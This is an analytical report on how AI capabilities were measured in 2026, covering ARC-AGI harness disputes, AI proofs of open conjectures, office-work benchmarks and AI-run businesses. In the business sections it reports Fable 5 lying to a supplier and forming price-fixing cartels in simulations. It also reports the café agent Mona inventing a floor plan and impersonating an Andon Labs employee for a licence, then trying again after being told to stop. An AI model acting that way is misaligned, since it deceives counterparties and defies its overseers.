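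Because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, a system gains little by memorising old answers, but it can still get used to the sort of rule that puzzle authors like. Cognizant trained a model with just 75 million weights on only ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip, and the model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1, with two guesses at each. Practice with the format must therefore account for much of what version 1 measures. The same design solved only about 17% of the puzzles in version 2, which keeps the format but has harder rules.

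In the 2025 contest on version 2's private puzzles, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), although people with no training could solve all the tasks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that, a year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen of Austria's Fields Model Initiative, reached 91.25%. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the system ran on open-source AI without internet access. It therefore could not look up answers during the test. But the team had designed its system for this kind of puzzle, and Chollet wanted tasks that were new to the developers as well as to their systems.

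Models built for general use do as well as the specialised entries. In ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scores 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2. Those scores leave little room to measure further progress with grid puzzles.

### Games without instructions

Version 3 replaces the grids with turn-based games. At the launch in March, ARC Prize (2026) said that human designers had made each game by hand and that players would get no instructions, rules or stated goal. Players have to experiment to learn how the game responds and what counts as winning, then apply that knowledge to harder levels. A model receives each screen as text, along with the current level number.

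In one of the games, cd82, the player has a container of paint and some numbered actions, and a picture appears in the top left corner. By experimenting, the player can find that action 3 turns the container and action 5 pours the paint. The player must then realise that the picture is a target, and that copying it requires lining the container up correctly before dipping it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* recounts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out what both actions did by its sixth step but never combined them.

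ARC Prize gave the games to people before drawing conclusions about machines. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants and 135 games. Their play supplies the baseline for a score called relative human action efficiency. Under the rule announced at launch, if the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, the level's score is

(h/a)², with a maximum of 1

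and a level that the system never finishes scores zero. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. The squaring punishes a system that wins by trying everything. It also means that a score of 8% need not mean that a system finished 8% of the levels. A system that finished every level with three and a half times the baseline's actions would get about the same score.

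People can solve every game, but an individual player often takes more actions than the baseline, so the launch announcement's line "Humans score 100%" is also easy to misread. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 60% may therefore play more efficiently than most of the testers, even though its score is well below the official human figure.

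At launch, no leading model reached 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Failures like the one in cd82 were the most common. The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

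Like Herbert Simon's architect, GPT-5.5 filled the gaps by recalling something familiar, but what it recalled was wrong for the game. Such mistakes matter beyond games because a system that relies on resemblance needs a way to detect when a resemblance is misleading, and in spring 2026 the leading models were poor at this.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

On 9 July 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, at 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 translated parts of the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

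OpenAI suspected that Sol's low score was due more to the test's harness than to the model. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and its turns to act. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that hurt Sol. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

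OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it already used in its products. One kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, replaced a long history with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The 38.3% is not directly comparable with the official 7.8%, which came from unpublished games. OpenAI also reports that Sol completed all six levels of one game with these settings, while no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

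GPT-6 Astra followed at the start of September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model chooses which notes to carry forward, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories. Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play.

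ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, specifies that this figure is from a run with the adapter and covers only the levels Astra completed. Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. Since that run scored 98.6%, excluding incomplete levels can't have made Astra look much better.

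By the time ARC Prize announced its contest results on 4 December, several models had come close to the maximum. For each, the table shows the standard-harness score reported by Faisal and ARC Prize, and the highest score ARC Prize lists.

| Model | First listed (2026) | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
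| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard harness but behind both OpenAI models when each model's highest score is compared.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness so that the models' weaknesses would show. This also makes a difference in score more likely to come from the models than from the software that engineers built around them. A company that can choose its own harness can keep adjusting it until the score goes up. ARC Prize also argued that a future general AI shouldn't need outside help to solve a new task.

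OpenAI replied that no harness is neutral. Sol had been trained to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so deleting that reasoning put it in a situation it would never face in ordinary use. A person who forgot every plan between moves would also do badly at learning a game, and it would be wrong to blame weak reasoning.

Chollet conceded much of this in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but called general settings fair if the company did not develop them for the test and any customer can use them. He recognised that comparisons are less even when companies use different settings, but accepted this as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

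Careless comparisons have caused more confusion than the dispute itself. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in less than two months. TNW also notes that, in ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness at maximum effort.

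That row fits OpenAI's explanation at least as well as it fits TNW's interpretation that the software mattered more than the reasoning. If the standard harness keeps making a model rediscover what it has already learned, some of the extra effort at each turn goes into relearning it. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

The adapter score is better evidence of whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems. The adapter adds memory, which a person taking the same test would also have, and gives the model no information about the games. The standard harness remains useful for comparing models. Neither argument applies to a harness designed for a particular kind of task. TNW reports that Nvidia built such a harness and that Opus 5 cleared every level with it, up from 30.2%. Before crediting such a result to the model, an examiner would need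 to know how much of the strategy the engineers wrote into the software.

The contest for outside teams also shows the value of memory. Tufa Labs won the version 3 competition with 72.56%. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers with a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. No team claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

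### Were the games still unfamiliar?

Each hidden game was new to the models, but the style of game had been public since March. Unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was still in development after that. Anthropic has not explained the model's gain. A company could have paid people to record how they explore such games, including how they make mistakes and recover from them, and trained a model on the recordings.

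A private test gives this suspicion some support. Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, an unpublished set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less common way. Ning considers the pattern consistent with training on data from this kind of game, although the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

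If a model states the rules before its first move, it has recognised the game, so its success doesn't show much about how it explores an unfamiliar one. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from one person's benchmark and concerns a July model that later models have far outscored on version 3. A similar private test of Astra or Fable 5.2 would be more useful, since near-perfect scores on version 3 alone cannot show whether a model learns any game quickly or has become very good at one genre.

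Outside the benchmark, OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ends. The training data could not have included guides to the finished game. It probably included a lot about the original *Slay the Spire*, so the challenge was closer to a new combination than to a new domain, in the terms of the last section.

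ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score on version 3 would not prove that a system was general, and repeated this when Astra came close. When OpenAI presented Astra's result as the start of the AGI era, Knoop answered that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". In its post on Astra, ARC Prize notes that the games are narrow in scope and format, that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and that each game has a fixed goal, whereas real situations are more complex and open-ended.

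The fixed goal is the most important of these limits for the two-part criterion. Version 3 does not test ill-defined problems, because a designer chose the goal in advance and the game's program detects success and moves the player to the next level. The player only has to find out what the goal is, such as the target picture in cd82. The island council has to decide for itself what its road or ferry should achieve, and nothing signals when it has decided well.

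### Proofs that nobody had written

Open conjectures in mathematics avoid some of the uncertainty about training data, because nobody can have published a finished proof of a conjecture that is still open. Answers to exam-style problems may be in the training data, and by September 2026 the best scores on such tests were close to the maximum. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems with definite answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025.

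AI models also solved open problems over the same months. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points joined by lines. A network is bridgeless if it stays connected when any single line is removed. The conjecture holds that every bridgeless network has a collection of closed loops that together run along each line exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's games. Skill at one kind of unfamiliar, checkable problem evidently does not guarantee a good score on another, at least when the harness repeatedly erases the model's memory.

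AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Place n points on a flat surface and count the pairs that lie exactly one unit apart. Four points can produce at most five such pairs out of six, when they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how fast the largest possible count, u(n), grows. A suitably scaled square grid makes it grow slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for every ε > 0, however small,

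u(n) < n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

Refuting this requires only one fixed number δ > 0 and arrangements of more and more points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. With δ = 0.01, the extra factor would be only about 1.15 at a million points, but it would grow without limit as points were added. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter had shown in 1984 that u(n) can never exceed a constant times n^(4/3). People had therefore supplied the question, the grid to beat and a limit on how far any arrangement could beat it. The search for a better arrangement had a clear target, though most mathematicians would have expected it to fail.

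The Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in November 2026, is much more famous. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part ½. The positions of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard smooth estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that

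|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · log x / 8π for all x ≥ 2,657,

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159. For x equal to a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate can be off by at most about 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified the proof the day after its release. The first version had 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports.

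Because Alpöge guided Claude, the result belongs to both of them, and Alpöge's short description doesn't make clear who had which idea. Other people had defined the problem much earlier. Riemann posed the question, and Lean's shared library already contained a formal statement of it. Claude could have a program check as many candidate proofs as necessary, and a rejected proof did no harm, which makes this a clear example of what McCarthy called a well-defined problem.

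Credit is harder to assign for another of the autumn's results. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports a dispute over where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the central idea and the agents used it to complete the proof. The proof is correct either way, so checking it can't settle who supplied the idea.

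These proofs may not show that AI can solve problems outside its training distribution. Each may consist of known techniques in a new order, and with enough computing power a system can try a great many such combinations. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers describe the year's achievement similarly, as showing that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them.

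The objection has some force, but it would also disqualify most human mathematics. The people who had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years knew the published techniques as well as anyone. What they lacked therefore mattered for the solution, as the criterion requires. Blind search is far too slow to explain the success.

These results show little about how reliable the systems are, because companies announce the conjectures their systems settle and seldom list the ones they tried and failed to settle. An ARC-AGI score takes failures into account, but a famous proof shows only that a system succeeded once, with whatever help it had.

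### Solving a problem and finding a concept

Mathematicians do more than settle questions that others have written down. In *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007), the mathematician Terence Tao lists many ways in which mathematics can be good. He lists breakthroughs on important problems separately from building a theory that unifies existing results, finding an insight that simplifies a subject, and having the vision to set out a fruitful programme or group of conjectures. The 2026 proofs are clear examples of such breakthroughs. The unit distance result may also count as what Tao calls discovery, which includes unexpected counterexamples.

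A case from the nineteenth century shows why finding a concept is a different task. Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, apart from their order, so 6 is always 2 × 3. Mathematicians wanted to use the same fact in larger number systems, such as the numbers a + b√−5 with whole a and b. There it fails, because

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

and none of these four factors splits any further. Ernst Kummer, who met the same failure in related systems, responded in the 1840s by inventing "ideal numbers". Richard Dedekind later turned these into ideals, which are certain sets of numbers that one can multiply together. In the example, the ideals belonging to 2 and 3 do split further, and both ways of writing 6 lead to the same list of prime ideals. Unique factorisation returns, for ideals instead of numbers.

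Nobody had asked Kummer to find an object called an ideal. A program can check each theorem about ideals, but it could not have shown that this was the right definition among the countless consistent ones he might have written down. The definition's value became clear over decades, as other mathematicians used it on questions he had not considered. Under the criterion, the moves, the goal and the test of success were all partly missing.

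The two kinds of work partly overlap. Kummer was pursuing particular questions about numbers when he found his concept, and a system that proves a deep theorem may have to invent a useful idea to do so. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain such an idea among its 76,000 lines. The checker can only confirm that the steps are valid, so people will have to read the proof, extract anything that looks general and try it elsewhere to find out whether it is useful.

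ARC Prize has moved in the same direction. According to Faisal, version 4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas as well as applying known ones. The designers will have to decide how to mark an invention. If they store the expected idea in advance, they will be testing whether a system can rediscover it, but without a stored answer, marking will require judges or take years.

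### Which cells the results fill

The table in the first section gives a proof of an open conjecture, in a form that a proof checker accepts, as its example for unfamiliar but well-defined problems. AI systems produced such proofs more than once in 2026, on problems far harder than the criterion requires. They have therefore met the first half of the criterion for problems that come with a test, although Alpöge's guidance is a reason to credit the Riemann proof to a partnership.

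The ARC-AGI results belong in the same column. Versions 1 and 2 have become more familiar as developers practised on the format. Version 3 still has new rules in each game, and the best models now learn them in fewer actions than most people, although nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games the models trained on. Version 3 is also slightly ill-defined, since the player starts without knowing the goal. To be more ill-defined, a game like cd82 would have to provide paint but no target picture, so that the player had to decide what was worth painting and somebody else had to judge whether the result was good.

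## Open-ended work that has no answer key

Much paid work ends with one person judging whether something another person made, such as a report or a research plan, is good, as cd82 would if it had no target picture. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks leave out such work. In real workplaces, tasks depend on other tasks and people, goals change during the work, and colleagues may disagree about the finished result.

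Examiners have four main ways to score open-ended work. They can ask experts which of two outputs they prefer, mark against a list of criteria, have an AI model do the marking, or let the system act and see what happens. All four are less consistent than a program that compares responses with a stored answer, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

### What passing the tests leaves out

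Programming shows the difference well, because software can mark part of the work and people can mark the rest. Most software projects have automated tests, which run a piece of code and check that it does what it should. A project's maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions and comes with documentation and its own tests.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with reviewers' judgments in August 2025. It gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests on about 38% of them, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to use without further work.

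In a larger study in March 2026, METR asked maintainers to review solutions that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests. They also rejected some human-written solutions that their projects had adopted, and METR corrected for this. Human contributors can normally revise their work after a first review, but the agents could not, so much of the rejected code may have needed only small repairs. Still, an agent that scores 60% on the tests might score only about 30% by the maintainers' standard.

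### Four ways to mark, and how each goes wrong

To find out what experts prefer, an examiner shows them one piece of work by a professional and one by an AI system, without revealing which is which. This is expensive, because one professional has to do the task and another has to read both versions. Experts also disagree. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, two experts judging the same pair agreed only about 71% of the time. Presentation may sway them too. Claude came first in GDPval's early results and did especially well on visual quality, although GPT-5 was more accurate and better at following instructions. A preference also shows only which output is better, not whether either is good enough.

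Qualified judges are also getting harder to find. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, who builds AI tests at Prime Intellect, says test builders first hired undergraduates, then doctoral students, and now hire leading experts, whose answers are sometimes slightly wrong. Jordan Schneider compares judging answers to questions that have no right answer with judging a job applicant.

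A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks one by one. Most of the effort comes at the start, when an expert writes the list, which graders can then reuse for every new system. Rubrics typically err by giving no credit for anything the author didn't think of. For the island's problem, graders might award points for comparing three routes for the road. An adviser could earn those points by comparing three hopeless routes, but not by making a convincing case for a ferry.

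AI graders can judge thousands of outputs by preference or rubric for a small fraction of what experts charge. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). But two graders with the same agreement rate can make different mistakes. Human disagreements may partly cancel out over many comparisons, whereas a model that favours long or confident answers will bias the scores towards them however many it grades. An AI grader may also miss the same errors as the system it is grading.

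The fourth method is to measure results in the world, such as a shop's profit or the number of people who come to an event. This can take months and real money, and somebody has to bear the consequences of the system's mistakes. Luck can decide a single trial. The typical error is to count one result and ignore the rest of what people wanted, such as counting a shop's profit when the manager made it by cheating suppliers.

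### Office work with a written brief

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including real estate brokers and financial advisers. Professionals with an average of about 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and each task takes an expert seven hours on average. The human baseline is a professional's own finished work.

In the first blind comparisons, which covered 220 of the tasks, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December (Arora, *GDPVAL*, 2025). Wiblin's podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on 3 July 2026, gave a chance below 5% that a grader would prefer the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's.

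The last figure isn't directly comparable with the first, because AI models did the later grading. Wiblin thinks a human panel might have been less generous, but notes that AI graders had still preferred the human work less than a year before, so the models had clearly improved. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also runs a version of GDPval in which an AI grader compares pairs of outputs. It turns the results into ratings like those of chess players. If two systems have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that the grader prefers A's work is

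P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means that the grader prefers the higher-rated system's answer ten times as often as the lower-rated one's. A model would have to lead by about 510 points for the human's answer to win only 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 led the ranking in June 2026 with 1,890 points, but that rating is meaningful only in comparison with the ratings of the systems it competed against. It does not measure how many of the outputs a client could have used.

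For GDPval tasks, someone has also already written the brief, collected the files and decided what to deliver. The system has to work out part of what counts as good work, but it seldom has to set the goal. A near-perfect score is therefore strong evidence that a model can do well-specified office assignments, but much weaker evidence that it could do the jobs those assignments came from.

Artificial Analysis released a messier test, AA-Briefcase, in the summer of 2026. Its 91 tasks represent projects lasting several weeks, and the system must find what it needs among thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Graders mark the results against rubrics. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.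 Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. The cost per task ranged from about 4 cents for the cheapest model to over $31 for Fable 5.

In the same summer, Fable 5 beat professionals more than 95% of the time on one test of office work and fully completed 3% of the tasks on another. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. If a rubric has 20 criteria and a system has an independent 85% chance of meeting each, it will meet all of them only about 4% of the time. A skilled consultant might not do much better, but the published results include no human score for comparison.

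ShellBench, a newer test, covers personal errands. Its tasks draw on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents and involve calendars, receipts, outdated information and fraudulent emails. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra did best, but fewer than half of the tasks were completed on all three of its identical attempts. Across all the models, about 10% of attempts produced broadly the right result but broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, the agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. People don't mention such a need when they ask for a calendar to be rearranged, because they expect a sensible assistant to account for it. Missing an unstated requirement like this is a typical failure on ill-defined work.

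The ranking also changed with the harness. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in another, so these scores reflect both the model and the harness, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did.

### AI systems that run a business

A business has to make money, but nearly everything else is left to its manager. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built a test of this kind of work called Vending-Bench 2, in which an AI system starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It chooses stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The reported score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

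Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Andon Labs thinks a good human player could make more than $60,000, but its estimate isn't based on people playing. The best strategy seems to depend on quirks of the simulation, such as talking suppliers into almost giving their goods away and then selling only items with very high margins. The models rarely analysed how to maximise profit. A person might have noticed this strategy, but that wouldn't show much about their ability to run a real shop.

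In a competitive version of the test, several models run rival vending machines and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price for everyone, then soon undercut it.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another of the company's business simulations. Wiblin notes that some recent models have earned less on Vending-Bench because their developers trained them to behave more ethically. A model's bank balance is easy to measure, but it can fall as the model becomes what employers would consider a better manager.

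The AI Village gives groups of AI models small real-world projects, such as raising money for charity or arranging an event. By July 2026, the models had raised $2,000, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 worth of merchandise and found 98 subscribers for a newsletter. Wiblin calls this a thin record for a project that had been running for more than a year. The models no longer lost track of their situation as earlier ones had, but they spent too much time planning instead of acting. Their rate of progress is hard to measure because the project's tasks, models and software kept changing, and no human team did the same jobs for comparison.

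Andon Labs has also put AI systems in charge of real businesses. A system called Luna, built around Claude, runs a shop in San Francisco, and one called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. They hire staff, order stock and deal with government offices. Wiblin's figures for early July 2026 are:

| | San Francisco shop | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| **Time in operation** | About three months | About two months |
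| **Opening bank balance** | $94,000 | $18,000 |
| **Balance in early July** | $64,000 | $2,000 |

Mona arranged electricity and broadband, managed two baristas and sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. It also made up a floor plan for an outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them. It pretended to be an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, and after Andon Labs told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. Luna handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning.

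Neither business was making money, but many new cafés run by people also fail, and most of the shop's losses came from rent. A fair comparison would need human managers who started with the same premises, money and staff, preferably at several sites. Without that, we can't tell from the balances how much worse the systems were than a person. The false identities are easier to judge, since a human manager who used one twice would probably lose the job. The figures also come from systems running before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so they don't set a limit on what AI could do by December.

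### Research as a case of its own

AI companies care most about open-ended work in AI research, because a system that could do it well would help build its successors. Research tasks range from checkable to wicked, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested one near the checkable end. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two groups can be compared because running time is a single number that everyone wants to reduce, but no such number exists for deciding which script was worth writing.

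OpenAI measures a wider range of research tasks by studying what its own researchers ask agents to do. *Research acceleration* (2026) explained in September that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. In results updated in November, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from March to October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

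The rates varied more between kinds of work. The table's figures all come from the November report, some directly and some as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed by agents on their own |
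|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents succeeded much less often at serving code than at writing, even though programs can test the code far more easily than they can mark writing. This is surprising if checkable tasks are supposed to be easier. The code may be harder because, in a large private system, it has to fit with thousands of decisions that no benchmark includes. "Success" may also be a lower bar for a memo than for code that has to run. The table therefore doesn't show how success changes with messiness.

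The method also affects the totals. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed some of the most open-ended ones. The November rates count only work that agents finished alone, which matters because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September analysis had needed at least one human intervention. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rates would rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail, and would understate improvement if researchers responded to better models by delegating harder work.

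### Choosing what to work on

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which questions and results deserve more work. Anthropic tested one part of it using past decisions by its staff. When people thought a researcher had taken a wrong direction, Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. When they thought the researcher had chosen well, its suggestion was better only 20% of the time.

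The 64% is much less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a person and a model are equally skilled and each independently picks a good direction half the time. If an examiner looks only at cases in which the person chose badly, the model will have done better in half of them without having any advantage. The two percentages can be combined only if somebody knows how often researchers choose badly. If that share is q, the model proposes the better direction in

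0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all decisions, which is more than half only if q is above about 68%. Even this assumes that the selected cases represent all the others, and Anthropic had picked them by hand. AI models also did the judging, although they could see how each direction had turned out. A failure to beat a good choice isn't necessarily a bad suggestion, since the model may have proposed something equally good. What the test does show is that Mythos could often have helped a researcher who was about to make a mistake, provided that the researcher could tell when to listen.

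AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more demanding test by a team centred at Princeton. The team gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors. The answers could not have been in the training data or on the web. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to write their own papers, which the original authors then reviewed.

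The authors rejected both papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them quickly after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers that the agents consulted pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. An open research question has no natural stopping point, and both agents chose theirs badly, stopping with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

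Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. The project's leaders are well-known sceptics about rapid AI progress, as they acknowledge, and they recruited some collaborators who disagree with them. Better software around the models might fix some of the failures, such as the unspent budget. The refusal to return to a promising idea after one weak trial looks more like poor judgement, though team members disagree about its cause.

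*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, includes similar tests. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the test designs useful and that models scored the arguments less well than people. But METR rated the designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", an improvement on a year earlier, when models had been clearly below it. Designs could presumably meet that bar without being useful to METR.

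OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account when asked who had the main ideas behind recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some who worked on pretraining said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas. These are memories of collaborative work, so they can't establish exactly who contributed what. Infobae also quotes a researcher who had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

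### Is the gap between clean and messy tasks closing?

Forecasters often call work "messy" when it has unclear goals, slow feedback and a changing situation. AI systems do worse on messy work than on clean tasks, but for a forecast it matters more whether the gap is shrinking, holding steady or growing. If performance on both improves at the same rate, progress on coding tests can help to date progress on management or research. If AI improves much more slowly on messy work, it could reach a given level in coding many years before it reaches that level in those fields.

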